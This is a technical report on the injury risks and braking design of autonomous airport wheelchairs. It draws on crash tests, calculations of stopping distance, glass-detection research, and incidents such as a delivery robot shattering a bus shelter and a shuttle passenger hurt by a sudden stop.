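Industrial safety tests have the same bias towards healthy adults. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated three robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a library. They point out that industrial standards assume people are healthy workers who have learned about the risks of their workplace, which is not true in places with children and older people. Robotic wheelchairs in an airport are likely to have many frail pedestrians around them, including other passengers waiting for help.

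### The pedestrian's own speed

The speeds in the crash tests are impact speeds, and the dummies were standing still. In a real collision, the pedestrian's movement can add to the device's:

Impact speed = v_d + v_p cos θ

Here v_d is the device's speed, v_p is the pedestrian's speed, and θ is the angle between the pedestrian's direction and a line straight towards the device. A pedestrian walking directly at the device adds their full speed to the frontal impact speed, one crossing at a right angle adds nothing, and one walking away reduces it.

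Paez-Granados and Billard take 1.5 m/s as an adult's walking speed. If an adult walks straight into a stationary chair at that pace, the impact speed is already at the 1.5 m/s threshold, and any forward motion of the chair pushes it higher. No speed limit can therefore guarantee that a head-on collision stays within the threshold, though braking before contact helps.

The same arithmetic explains why the paper predicts a concussion for a small child at a device speed of only 0.15 m/s (0.3 mph). The prediction comes from a computer model that the researchers fitted to their head-impact data. The model assumes that the child is moving toward the device at 1.5 m/s, so the impact speed is 1.65 m/s, nearly all of it from the child. Running at 1.5 m/s into a stationary post of the same hard nylon would be almost as harmful.

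The figure is consistent with the crash tests. The supplement gives a concussion threshold for young people of 62.4 g, plus or minus 29. The child dummy's head reached 30 g at 1.0 m/s, 62 g at 1.5 m/s and 194 g at 3.1 m/s. The 1.5 m/s test was therefore borderline for concussion, even though its risk of serious head injury was 0.1 per cent. Paez-Granados and Billard give 1.1 m/s as a regular walking pace for a child of this age. If a child walked towards a device at that pace, the device could travel at about 0.55 m/s before a head-on impact reached the model's threshold.

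The paper also reports a 5 per cent risk of skull fracture in children at 1.41 m/s, but it is inconsistent about which speed this is. The main text gives it as the relative speed, while the supplement gives it as the device's own speed, with an impact speed of about 3.0 m/s. The supplement must be right, because the child dummy's head acceleration exceeded 180 g, the level for a 5 per cent fracture risk, only in the 3.1 m/s test.

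Whether a device would hit a child's head depends on its shape. The researchers mounted the nylon plate on an adjustable frame so that it could reach the head, at 84 centimetres. A tall cabin like that of ZMP's RakuRo, at 1.09 metres, could also reach it. The front of an ordinary wheelchair is mostly footrests, the seat and the rider's knees, so it is more likely to hit a standing child in the legs or chest.

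### Why a soft cover helps more than a lighter chair

The model treats the device and the head as two bodies pressing together. The force between them is:

F = kxⁿ(1 + αẋ)

Here x is how far the surfaces have pressed into each other, ẋ is how fast they are doing so, and k is the stiffness of the contact. Fitting the model to the crash data gave n = 2.5 and α = 2.2. If we leave out the damping term αẋ, the peak acceleration of a given head is proportional to:

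k^0.29 × μ^0.71 × v^1.43

μ is the combined mass from the energy calculation, and it cannot exceed the mass of the head. With a 2.7 kg head, μ is 2.38 kg for a 20 kg device and 2.66 kg for a 200 kg device. A tenfold increase in the device's mass therefore raises the peak acceleration by less than 10 per cent. In the full model, a 20 kg device produced 94 per cent of the acceleration of a 200 kg one. Risks fell substantially only for devices under 10 kg, which are far too light to carry a person.

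That result applies to a head that is free to move. In the chest tests at 3.1 m/s, the risk was 50.8 per cent with the heavier device and 32.4 per cent with the lighter one. The repeat impact gave 40 per cent, so chance may explain part of the difference. Mass would matter much more for someone trapped against a wall, who can't move away with the blow.

Covering the device has a much larger effect because materials vary widely in stiffness. In the model, going from nylon to EPDM, a soft rubber, makes the contact about 250 times less stiff. Peak acceleration varies with stiffness to the power of 0.29, so it falls by roughly four-fifths. Paez-Granados and Billard's full model gives reductions of up to 82 per cent in peak acceleration and 93 per cent in HIC. HDPE, a plastic softer than nylon, reduced injury by 29 per cent, and carbon fibre increased it by 15 per cent.

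The crash tests used only nylon, so the figures for rubber come from simulations, although the researchers report that these figures match earlier studies of surface materials. The cover also has to be thick enough. To bring a head from 3.1 m/s to the speed of the device without exceeding 62 g, it must compress by at least 8 millimetres, even if it resists with a constant force. Real padding resists weakly at first and can't compress to nothing, so it has to be considerably thicker. A thin rubber layer over a steel frame would feel soft to the touch but wouldn't keep the head's acceleration within that limit.

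Paez-Granados and Billard propose testing surface materials against two limits, a head injury criterion (HIC) below 500 and a peak acceleration below 62 g. A buyer could ask for test results at the heights where the device would hit a child and an adult's shin, including at the footplate.

### Falling after the impact

A collision can also knock someone over, and hitting the ground may injure them more than the device does. Every impact toppled the dummy, except two in which the adult dummy's release mechanism failed. The estimated risk of serious head injury from hitting the concrete was above 50 per cent in seven of the child dummy's 14 falls and one of the adult dummy's three.

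Going slower did not reliably make the falls less dangerous. The child's risk of serious head injury ranged from 38 to 62 per cent after the four impacts at 1.0 m/s, from 7 to 68 per cent after those at 1.5 m/s, and from below 1 to 99 per cent after the fastest impacts. Gravity accounts for most of the speed at which the head hits the floor. A head that drops 1 metre lands at about 4.4 m/s, whatever the speed of the chair that started the fall. *Can Industrial Helmets Protect the Head in Simulated Falls and Trips?* likewise uses impact speeds of up to 5.5 m/s in helmet tests based on 1,692 simulated trips and falls.

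Dummies exaggerate this danger because they cannot step to regain their balance or put out a hand. *Development of a Fall-Specific Impact Testing Method to Evaluate Safety Helmet Performance* describes how people's voluntary and involuntary movements make head impacts less severe. Even among older people in long-term care, only about a third of falls involve a head impact, according to *Evaluating the effects of an exercise program (Staying UpRight) for older adults*. Most of these impacts happen when someone falls forward while walking and an outstretched hand no longer protects them.

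How often a person would fall is the largest unknown. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reviews research on how age, health and terrain affect people's ability to recover from a push. Paez-Granados and Billard add that someone who sees the device coming is more likely to stay upright. As a rough illustration, suppose that a third of falls involve a head impact and that half of those impacts cause serious injury, about the average for the child dummy after the 1.0 m/s collisions. Falls alone would then put the risk of serious injury above 5 per cent if more than about 30 per cent of the people struck fell. This calculation combines data on older adults with data from a child dummy, so it shows only that the result depends heavily on how many people fall.

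Hospital records offer a limited check. *Characteristics and costs of electric scooter injuries in Helsinki* covers 446 injured people, including nine pedestrians struck by a scooter and three cyclists who collided with one. Ten of these twelve had minor injuries and two had moderate ones. That is mildly reassuring, but even if one in five such injuries were serious, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing none among twelve people. Electric scooters also differ from wheelchairs in weight, shape and speed.

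### Choosing between 2.2 mph and 6 km/h

The table below compares the two speeds for the 140 kg chair. The HIC values are for a blow to the head of a child running straight at the device at 1.5 m/s. They are estimates from a power curve through the 1.5 and 3.1 m/s crash tests and assume a hard nylon surface.

| | 2.2 mph | 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Device speed | 0.98 m/s | 1.67 m/s |
| Kinetic energy | 68 J | 195 J |
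| Impact speed, pedestrian standing | 0.98 m/s | 1.67 m/s |
| Impact speed, pedestrian approaching at 1.5 m/s | 2.48 m/s | 3.17 m/s |
| Estimated HIC15, child approaching at 1.5 m/s | about 250 | about 590 |
| Time to travel 300 metres | 5 min 5 s | 3 min |

At 6 km/h (3.7 mph), a head-on collision is slightly faster than the worst crash tests, and the estimated HIC is above 500, the value that marks a 5 per cent risk of serious injury. At 2.2 mph, the estimated HIC is about half that. A collision at either speed could still cause a concussion or a broken shin, and neither speed does much to soften a fall. For a busy terminal, 2.2 mph is still clearly the better maximum, and it also shortens the chair's stopping distance. Where small children gather, a slow zone of about 0.5 m/s (1.1 mph) would keep a head-on impact with a walking child just below the modelled concussion threshold.

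The main drawback is longer travel time. On a 300-metre route, the slower chair takes about two minutes longer in each direction. At nine rides a day, roughly the average at Haneda, this adds less than 40 minutes per chair. The delay may matter more to a passenger who is late for a flight than to the operator. In Singapore, where the limit also affects delivery workers who use mobility aids, Baey acknowledged slower travel as the trade-off. Siow (2026) says in *Impact of new PMA rules on number of users and summonses issued* that the transport authority does not track how many of these aids are on the paths, so the government may find it hard to measure the limit's benefit.

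A slow device can also get in the way. In *Pedestrian*, Strigina, Schrödel and colleagues (2025) report running a robot along an urban route for four weeks. They found that slower speeds caused congestion, while higher speeds increased psychological stress. Narrow paths and dense crowds made conflicts more likely. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s, the speed in the crash study, would gain half a metre on WHILL's chair every second and need room to pass.

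The slower chair also spends 70 per cent longer among pedestrians on each trip, so more people may cross its path. This is unlikely to cancel the benefit of the lower speed, because in the crash tests, increasing the impact speed from 1.5 to 3.1 m/s raised the child's risk of serious head injury from 0.1 to 14 per cent.

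## Designing automatic braking for obstacles

A low speed limit makes a collision less harmful and gives the automatic brake more time to prevent one, but how much time it needs depends on the obstacle. Even if the brake always stops the device before it hits a pillar, it may act too late when a person steps out from behind the pillar.

### From a laser reading to a standstill

Each lidar reading consists of a distance r and an angle φ from straight ahead. The software converts the pair into a position relative to the middle of the device's front edge:

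x = r cos φ (distance ahead)

y = r sin φ (distance to the side)

The device then tests whether the obstacle's position lies inside the protective zone. Suppose the zone is a rectangle 1 metre long that extends 40 centimetres to each side of the centre line. An obstacle detected 0.9 metres away at 20 degrees from the centre line is 85 centimetres ahead and 31 to the side, so it is inside the zone and triggers a stop. At the same distance but 40 degrees, the obstacle is 58 centimetres to the side, which is outside the zone, so the device drives on.

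To stop the device, the controller stops driving the motors, applies the brake and holds the device still. The device starts again once the zone has been clear for long enough.

Reaction time includes every delay before the brake reaches full force. For example, if a lidar scans 20 times a second, a person who enters the zone just after a scan could go undetected for up to 0.05 seconds. If the software waits for two more scans to confirm the reading, that adds 0.1 seconds. Computing and sending the command might take another 0.05 seconds, and the brake might take 0.1 seconds to reach full force, for a total of up to 0.3 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but a supplier should be able to give the real ones.

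### Stopping distance

The distance a device needs to stop is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking at 1 m/s², a chair travelling at 2.2 mph (0.98 m/s) covers 0.30 metres before the brake acts and 0.48 metres afterwards, or about 0.8 metres in all. At 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), the two parts are 0.50 and 1.39 metres, or about 1.9 metres. Harder braking shortens both distances:

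| Deceleration | From 2.2 mph | From 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.78 m | 1.89 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.54 m | 1.19 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.46 m | 0.96 m |

At the lower speed, tripling the braking force shortens the stopping distance by only about 30 centimetres. A slow chair can therefore brake gently, which is easier on the rider.

Deceleration also varies with the rider's weight and the slope unless the controller compensates. If a 60 kg chair brakes at 1 m/s² with a 50 kg rider, the same braking force gives only 0.65 m/s² with a 110 kg rider, and the stopping distance from 2.2 mph grows to about 1.04 metres. On a downward ramp of 1 in 20, gravity cancels nearly half of a 1 m/s² deceleration, so the chair needs about 1.2 metres to stop even with the lighter rider. An acceptance test should use the heaviest permitted rider on the steepest downhill part of the route.

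The protective zone has to be longer than the stopping distance, with perhaps 20 centimetres added for sensor error and a comfortable gap. It also has to shrink as the device slows, or a wheelchair could not get close to a desk. A common solution is to store several zones and switch between them. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page from the mobile robot maker MiR, describes preset zones that get larger as the robot drives faster.

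### People who are moving

The stopping-distance formula assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. A pedestrian walking towards the chair at 1.4 m/s keeps closing the gap while the chair reacts and brakes, so the chair needs an extra distance:

V·(t + v/a)

V is the pedestrian's speed, and the part in brackets is the chair's stopping time. A chair moving at 2.2 mph takes 1.28 seconds to stop, during which the pedestrian walks 1.8 metres. To stop before they meet, the chair has to start reacting when the pedestrian is about 2.6 metres away. If the chair is moving at 6 km/h, the distance is about 4.6 metres.

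*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to show that a rule of this kind works for every combination of speeds and distances in its model. The paper's version also allows for a robot that is still accelerating when the obstacle appears. The paper calls the result passive safety, meaning that the robot has stopped by the time anything touches it. The proof requires a known upper limit on how fast people move, so a rule based on 1.4 m/s does not protect a child who runs at 3 m/s.

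A chair with the 1-metre zone from the earlier example falls well short of passive safety. By the time its brake acts, the approaching pedestrian is less than 30 centimetres away. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and doesn't stop, the chair is still moving at 0.86 m/s when they collide, at a combined speed of about 2.3 m/s. In practice, most people look up and stop or step aside, so much of the brake's apparent success depends on their reactions.

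A passively safe robot can still stop where an approaching person has no room to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough distance to react and stop. If a pedestrian takes 0.7 seconds to react and slows at 2 m/s², this adds about 1.5 metres to the distance at which the chair must respond, bringing it to roughly 4 metres. The pedestrian may still have to stop, so passive friendly safety is not the same as yielding.

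A person who steps in from the side leaves the chair the least time to brake. Someone standing half a metre from the chair's path and walking at 1.4 m/s enters the path in 0.36 seconds. Even if the chair starts reacting at the person's first movement, by then it has been braking for less than 0.06 seconds and has slowed only from 0.98 to 0.93 m/s. If the person steps in 70 centimetres ahead of the chair and stops, the chair hits them at about 0.4 m/s, whereas a chair that had been travelling at 6 km/h would hit them at about 1.5 m/s.

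A wider zone would detect the person sooner. For a chair to begin braking by the time the person reaches its path, the zone must extend 42 centimetres beyond each side of the chair. For the chair to have stopped by then, the zone would have to extend 1.8 metres on each side, making it more than 4 metres wide. In WHILL's narrowest two-chair passage, the walls are about 33 centimetres from each chair, so even the 42-centimetre margin would make the chairs brake for the walls.

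The international standard for driverless factory trucks, ISO 3691-4, does not fully address this problem either. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that a truck must halt before it touches a stationary person, but that the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A supplier who cites this standard has not shown that its brake protects people who are walking.

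### Panasonic's two-stage brake

The best-documented early automatic brake for this kind of chair is on WHILL NEXT, which Panasonic developed with WHILL and tested at Haneda. *Robotic Personal Mobility Based on Automatic Braking and Autonomous Movement Technologies* (Uematsu, Imaoka et al., 2018) describes a 60 kg chair with a top speed of 6 km/h and a laser range finder at each front corner. The chair could drive itself, but the automatic brake was mainly for passengers steering with a joystick, many of them for the first time.

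The software does not use a fixed rectangle as its protective zone. It calculates the path the chair would follow if it braked at that moment, using its forward speed v and its turning speed ω. A turning chair moves along an arc, whose radius is:

While driving: v/ω

While braking: D(v)/θ(ω)

D is the distance the chair travels before it stops, and θ is the angle it turns through in that time. The radius of the braking arc can differ from that of the driving arc. A chair moving at 1 m/s and turning at 0.5 radians per second follows an arc with a radius of 2 metres. If it travels 0.8 metres and turns 0.275 radians while stopping, the braking arc has a radius of 2.9 metres, so the chair swings wider as it brakes. A zone based on the driving arc would be slightly misplaced.

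Uematsu and colleagues measured the gap between the stopped chair and the obstacle, both in straight driving and in turns. The gap matched the target on average, and the chair stopped short of the obstacle even allowing for variation in the braking distance.

A large gap between the chair and an obstacle reassures people but keeps the rider from reaching a cash machine or a shop shelf. The chair therefore stops in two stages. It first stops some distance away, then creeps closer and stops again if the rider keeps pushing the joystick towards the obstacle. This works well for a counter, but the chair doesn't distinguish counters from people, so it can also creep towards somebody's legs. At 0.3 m/s, it would need only about 14 centimetres to stop. In the example TÜV Rheinland gives, the ISO standard also limits trucks to 0.3 m/s when they drive with person detection muted.

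At Haneda, staff from Panasonic, the airport operator and an airline drove the chair around the restricted area of the international terminal and acted out 17 everyday scenes, such as buying from a vending machine or sitting at a café counter. In 13 of them, the brake prevented collisions without getting in the rider's way. The other four included driving down a narrow shop aisle and taking goods from a shelf, and some of these were difficult even in a manual wheelchair. The result therefore reflects the brake's convenience more than how often it fails. The riders were also employees rather than the inexperienced passengers the brake was meant for.

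The laser range finders detected chair legs only about 10 millimetres thick. They missed a few objects, including noticeboards with a gap at the height of the sensors. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that the airport could put plants under the boards.

They tested self-driving separately on a 260-metre stretch between gates 105 and 109. The chair made several round trips without losing track of its position and stopped for pedestrians who appeared in front of it. The team did not test it in the dense crowds that form at a gate just before boarding, because there was clearly no room for the chair to pass and they didn't want to disturb passengers. But many riders of an airport chair need to be at the gate at that time.

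### Slowing near obstacles

WHILL NEXT's automatic brake stops the chair for an obstacle but never slows it on the approach. Uematsu and colleagues chose this design because they reasoned that a beginner whose chair slows down by itself can't tell whether the joystick or the software is responsible, and so takes longer to learn to drive. The argument is reasonable, but the team didn't test it by comparing the two designs among beginners.

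Researchers at the Chiba Institute of Technology and the car-parts maker Aisin Seiki made the opposite choice for vehicles that carry people in pedestrian areas. *Pedestrian Space Mobility and Safety Technology* (Kodachi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2016) describes how they assessed the risks, then developed a function that automatically limits speed according to the surroundings. They evaluated it with a collision test and trials on public roads. An earlier paper on the project, *Verification of safety and convenience for person carrier robot* (Ochiai, Yang and colleagues, 2014), reports tests of a speed limit that depends on risks such as the distance to obstacles. The researchers examined how people drove the vehicle in daily life in Tsukuba, a Japanese city with a special zone for such robots.

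Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which a device can still stop within a free distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same reaction time and gentle braking as before, a chair with half a metre of free space may travel at up to 0.74 m/s, and one with 20 centimetres at up to 0.4 m/s. A chair that follows this curve slows gradually and is already moving slowly just before it stops.

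Slowing also helps with people who are beside the path. If a chair slows to 0.5 m/s whenever somebody is standing close to its route, its stopping distance falls from 0.78 to about 0.28 metres. If that person steps out, the chair either stops in time or hits them at a much lower speed. Slowing to 0.5 m/s for 2 metres adds only about two seconds, so a chair that passes 30 people one by one arrives a minute later.

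Panasonic's objection doesn't apply to a self-driving airport chair, because the rider isn't learning to steer it. For that chair, slowing first and stopping only as a last resort is the better design. WHILL's service chairs slow in narrow or busy corridors and speed up where there are fewer people, according to AviationPros. A slow zone drawn on the map won't slow the chair near a crowd that gathers outside the zone, so a buyer should ask whether the chair can also slow in response to its sensors.

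### Overhangs, thin objects and edges

A lidar that scans one flat plane may detect a table's legs but miss the tabletop, which is at the height of the rider's chest or knees. MiR warns in *General safety precautions* that its robots cannot reliably detect forklift forks or empty pallets because their safety scanners cover only a single plane. WHILL lists a "desk sensor" among its chair's features, presumably to detect surfaces that stick out above the main scan. Suitcase handles, open cabinet doors and the raised footrest of another wheelchair would make good test objects.

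Thin objects can fall between the laser beams. If the beams are half a degree apart, the gap between them is 17 millimetres at a distance of 2 metres and 9 millimetres at 1 metre. Ignoring the width of the beams, one is certain to hit a 10-millimetre chair leg only within about 1.15 metres. That is enough distance to stop at 2.2 mph (3.5 km/h) but not at 6 km/h, where a wheelchair needs 1.9 metres.

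Some systems ignore thin objects on purpose. MiR's person detection responds to obstacles wider than about 70 millimetres. Most adult legs are wider than that, but a crutch or a white cane is much thinner. In an airport, the tip of a blind pedestrian's cane may enter the chair's path before the pedestrian does, so a buyer should test the braking with a cane.

A downward-pointing sensor can detect the top of a staircase because the distance it measures suddenly increases where the floor drops. For example, a sensor 60 centimetres above the floor, aimed at a spot 1 metre ahead, normally measures 1.17 metres. If the floor there drops by a 15-centimetre step, the reading increases to about 1.46 metres. A sensor pointed straight down at the front wheels will detect the edge reliably but too late, because a chair travelling at 2.2 mph needs another 0.8 metres to stop. The sensor must therefore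 be aimed further ahead than the chair's stopping distance. This also applies on the return trip, when nobody is aboard to notice the stairs.

### Glass

Glass causes the same problem for automatic braking as for the mapping scan. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) explains that only light striking the pane almost squarely returns to the sensor, so the sensor picks up a small bright spot and the rest of the pane looks like empty space. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise describes lidar as detecting glass reliably mainly at close range and near a right angle.

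On Sunday 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood and shattered it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* gives the date, and the company said in ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026) that there were no reports of injuries. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that all three of the robot's sensors had simultaneously failed to detect the glass, in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit a shelter elsewhere in the city, but a remote operator had chosen to steer through that one.

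Kashani described the three sensors as layers, each of which normally catches what another misses. If each sensor missed one glass pane in a hundred and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss the same pane only once in a million. But the real rate may be far higher, because transparent glass can escape several light-based sensors at once. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle therefore helps more than adding another camera. Hopkins is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, since sound does not pass through it as light does.

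Ultrasound also has limits, particularly when a device approaches glass at an angle. Hopkins and colleagues tested a depth camera and an ultrasonic sensor on a small drone that they carried by hand towards a pane. When they approached head-on with nothing behind the glass, the system detected 96 per cent of the reflections that reveal a pane. With objects behind the glass, still head-on, it detected 80 per cent, or 66 per cent without the ultrasonic sensor. At an angle of just 5 degrees with objects behind the pane, it detected 41 per cent with or without the ultrasonic sensor. A wheelchair that turns towards a glass partition will often meet it at a much larger angle.

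Another approach is to find the glass with a camera and add it to the map. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine glass detection in camera images with lidar measurements of the surrounding frames. They drove a robot for 2.1 kilometres through nine building-scale scenes, and the best version of their system mapped 85 per cent of the glass. With a narrower camera view, it mapped 82 per cent, compared with at most 61 per cent for the other methods they tested. They also measured how much open floor each method wrongly marked as blocked, because a system can easily find more glass by marking too many places as glass, and a robot using that map would stop for panes that aren't there.

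Missing 15 per cent of the glass is too much for a safety brake, but a chair on a fixed route doesn't have to detect glass by itself, because the surveyor can mark every pane on the map by hand, as Rhino's engineers did with the museum's display cages. Strips of opaque film at lidar height let the sensor detect the glass even if the chair loses its position. The operator should test the chair after the windows have been washed, because clean glass can be harder to detect. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that dirt and snow had made Chicago's shelters easier to detect in winter.

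Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters. A slow zone beside a glass wall likewise makes a wheelchair slow down, and is worth having even where the glass is on the map.

### When the stop injures the rider

On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle made by the French company EasyMile was carrying two passengers through Columbus, Ohio, at 7.1 mph when it stopped abruptly. One passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024). *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) reports that the stop also flung the safety operator across the inside of the shuttle. US regulators then suspended passenger trips on all 16 EasyMile shuttles in the country, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger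 Injury in Ohio* (2020).

The shuttle stopped because its steering had deviated slightly from what its safety rules allowed, and it was programmed to stop whenever that happened. It was not about to hit anything. In a statement published by Smart Cities Dive (2020), EasyMile called the stop "the safest response". That may be true for people outside, since a vehicle with faulty steering should not keep driving. But the shuttle could probably have stopped more gently, because a small steering deviation at 7 mph rarely requires braking as hard as it would for a child in the road.

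A seated person stays in place during braking only if friction, a belt or their own muscles can slow them down with the vehicle. On a slippery seat with a friction coefficient of 0.3, an unbelted person who doesn't brace starts to slide at about 3 m/s², the hardest braking in the earlier table. Braking at 1 m/s² leaves a good margin, although a frail rider who is leaning forward or reaching for a bag has less.

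Cooper (1998), in *Braking Electric-Powered Wheelchairs*, tested braking methods with a crash-test dummy in eight powered wheelchairs. Letting go of the joystick stopped the chairs in 1.66 metres on average. Switching off the power was the most abrupt method and stopped them in 0.89 metres. If the chairs started at the same speed, switching off the power nearly doubled the average deceleration. The dummy fell out most often when it had neither a seat belt nor legrests.

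A designer can therefore make the automatic brake either cut the power or slow the motors under control. Cutting the power is simple and still works when the control software has failed, but it should be the backup. For an obstacle a metre away, controlled braking from 2.2 mph is enough, and it is much less likely than cutting the power to unseat the rider.

WHILL's chair has a seat belt, which AviationPros describes as optional. Operators should ask every rider to wear it and check that the rider can undo it without help, in case the chair gets stuck and the rider needs to get out. EasyMile's plan for returning to service after the Columbus injury included seat belts and a recorded warning that the shuttle could stop suddenly.

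Hard braking can also endanger people behind the chair. Someone following half a metre behind at the chair's speed might need 0.7 seconds to react. If the chair brakes at 3 m/s², they walk into it before they can react. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the gap is still about 25 centimetres when the person begins to slow down.

### False alarms

Smart Columbus lists insects and exhaust fumes among the things that can make a shuttle stop for no visible reason. Indoors, dust, steam from a food stall or a reflection from a polished floor could do the same. Each false alarm means another sudden stop for the rider, and frequent false alarms give staff a reason to shrink the protective zone.

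Even very rare sensor errors can cause frequent false stops. Suppose the lidar takes 500 readings of the protective zone in each of its 20 scans a second, and one reading in a million wrongly shows an object. A chair that brakes on a single reading would stop by mistake every 100 seconds on average. If it waits for a second scan to show an object in the same direction, and the errors are unrelated, it would stop by mistake about once every three years.

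However, waiting for two extra scans to confirm an obstacle takes 0.1 seconds, in which a chair at 2.2 mph travels 10 centimetres and an approaching pedestrian travels 14. Waiting also doesn't help with a cloud of steam, which stays in place for many scans and reflects light like a real object. The chair can start slowing on the first reading and wait for the second or third before stopping fully, so that most false alarms cause only a brief slowdown.

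EasyMile reduced sudden stops by adjusting its rules within its established safety limits. Smart Columbus (2020) said that such changes would reduce sudden stops "but not entirely prevent" them. Before accepting a similar change, an operator should have the supplier repeat the original braking tests, because a less sensitive brake may also miss a small child or a cane. The chair should record what triggered each stop so that staff can tell whether it keeps stopping at a spot because of a reflection or because people step out in front of it.

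### When to start moving again

After a stop, MiR's robots wait until the protective zone has been clear for at least two seconds. ManualsHive's *Operational Safety*, a manual for an OMRON mobile robot, describes a similar wait of at least two seconds, after which the robot checks that it has room to manoeuvre and plans a way around the obstacle. If it can't find one, it abandons the job and waits for another, which is acceptable when the robot is carrying a parcel but not when it is carrying a passenger who has a flight to catch.

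While driving itself, WHILL NEXT waits in front of an obstacle that blocks its route and continues automatically once the route is clear. Robert Silk, a Travel Weekly journalist who watched a demonstration of WHILL's airport chair, reports that after being stationary for a few seconds, the chair also gives a polite spoken request for the person in its way to move.

The two-second rule prevents the chair from lurching forward between the members of a family walking past. In a steady flow of people, it can also keep the chair waiting for a long time. If people cross the zone at random at an average rate of λ per second, the average time until a clear period of T seconds has passed is:

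(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

For a two-second clear period, this gives a wait of about 6 seconds when one person crosses every second and 27 seconds when two people do. The real wait would be longer, because each person takes time to cross. Shortening the clear period gets the chair moving sooner but leaves less time for a straggler. Restarting slowly is a better compromise, since a chair moving at 0.3 m/s can stop within about 14 centimetres.

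A lidar scan can be empty even when someone is lying on the floor. A person lying on their back is often less than 30 centimetres thick, so a lidar scanning at that height may miss them. A small child lying in front of the footplate would be even easier to miss. If the chair has just knocked somebody over, an automatic restart could drive it into them.

A pressure-sensitive bumper can prevent this because it registers contact directly, although it can't prevent the first impact. Even with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, a chair braking at 1 m/s² from 2.2 mph travels another half a metre after the bumper touches something. But the bumper's signal lets the controller distinguish a stop after contact from an ordinary one. A chair may restart by itself once an object has left its protective zone, but after any contact it should stay still until a member of staff has checked the floor around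 it and released it. Pressing the emergency stop should have the same effect, as it does on OMRON's robot.

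## Providing stop buttons and remote supervision

People need a way to stop a chair that is heading for the wrong gate or carrying a rider who has fallen ill, because obstacle braking won't respond to these problems. The device also needs to stop by itself if it loses contact with whoever is supervising it.

### Stop buttons for riders, bystanders and staff

The rider is closest to the controls and often notices trouble first. The pause function and the emergency stop button should work differently. The pause is for ordinary needs, such as picking up a dropped passport, so it can slow the chair gently and let the rider resume with a tap. The emergency stop must work even if the screen freezes.

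A stop button doesn't help if the rider is asleep, has weak hands or can't see a child approaching from behind. Even a quick rider may take 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the button, and the chair travels 1.5 metres in that time. Operators should ask people with arthritis, or with only one usable hand, to try the button with the seat belt fastened.

On the return trip, only a bystander or staff member can press the button. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s gains 0.42 metres a second on a chair moving at 2.2 mph, so a person 2 metres behind it needs almost five seconds to reach it. A bystander's button is therefore most useful when the chair is slow or stationary, for example when it has pinned somebody's foot or keeps nudging a pushchair. Many passers-by won't know the button exists, and a few may press it for fun and leave a rider stranded.

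Staff know what to do after the chair stops, but they may be far away. The fleet software shows them where the chair is, but an employee 100 metres away still needs more than a minute to walk there.

### How far a chair travels before a remote stop takes effect

A remote operator can order a stop without walking anywhere, but the order takes time. Suppose the video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes 1.2 seconds to recognise the danger and press the button, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the chair. The distance travelled before braking starts is:

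d = v × (video delay + human reaction + command delay)

d = 0.98 × (0.3 + 1.2 + 0.2) = 1.7 metres

With the same gentle braking as before, the chair travels another 0.48 metres before it stops, for a total of about 2.2 metres, compared with 0.8 metres when the automatic brake stops it. At 6 km/h, the remotely stopped chair travels 2.8 metres before it starts to brake and 4.2 metres in total.

In the earlier example, a person steps in from the side, 70 centimetres ahead of the chair. They enter its path after 0.36 seconds, when the operator's screen has shown them moving for only 0.06 seconds. The chair reaches them about a second before the operator's command takes effect. Most of the delay is the operator's reaction time, so halving both communication delays would save only 25 centimetres.

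The example also assumes that the operator is already looking at the right screen. If the operator spent five seconds looking at another one, the device would travel almost 5 metres further.

Remote stops are useful for problems that develop more slowly. If a chair misses a turning and heads for a staircase 10 metres away, it will take about 10 seconds to get there, so an attentive operator can stop it with nearly 8 metres to spare. The operator can also halt a chair that is turning on the spot or pushing against a barrier. A remote stop cannot replace the automatic brake, which has to prevent sudden collisions without the operator's help.

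### When the connection fails

A remote operator can't stop a chair that has lost its connection, so the chair has to detect the loss itself. The control station commonly sends a short signal at regular intervals, perhaps every 0.1 seconds, and the chair stops if it receives none for a set time. With a limit of 0.5 seconds, a chair moving at 2.2 mph travels about half a metre before it starts to brake.

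A short limit can cause many unnecessary stops. If a chair switched to a new wireless access point every 30 metres, and one switch in 50 took longer than the limit, the chair would stop unnecessarily about every 25 minutes of driving. The right limit depends on who is steering. If a person is steering remotely, even half a second without a connection leaves nobody in control. If the chair is steering itself and its automatic brake works without the network, it can reasonably continue for a few seconds while the connection recovers.

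Delayed or frozen video can be harder to notice than a complete loss of video. A frozen image of an empty corridor looks reassuring, so the system should check each frame's time stamp and warn the operator when the video is out of date.

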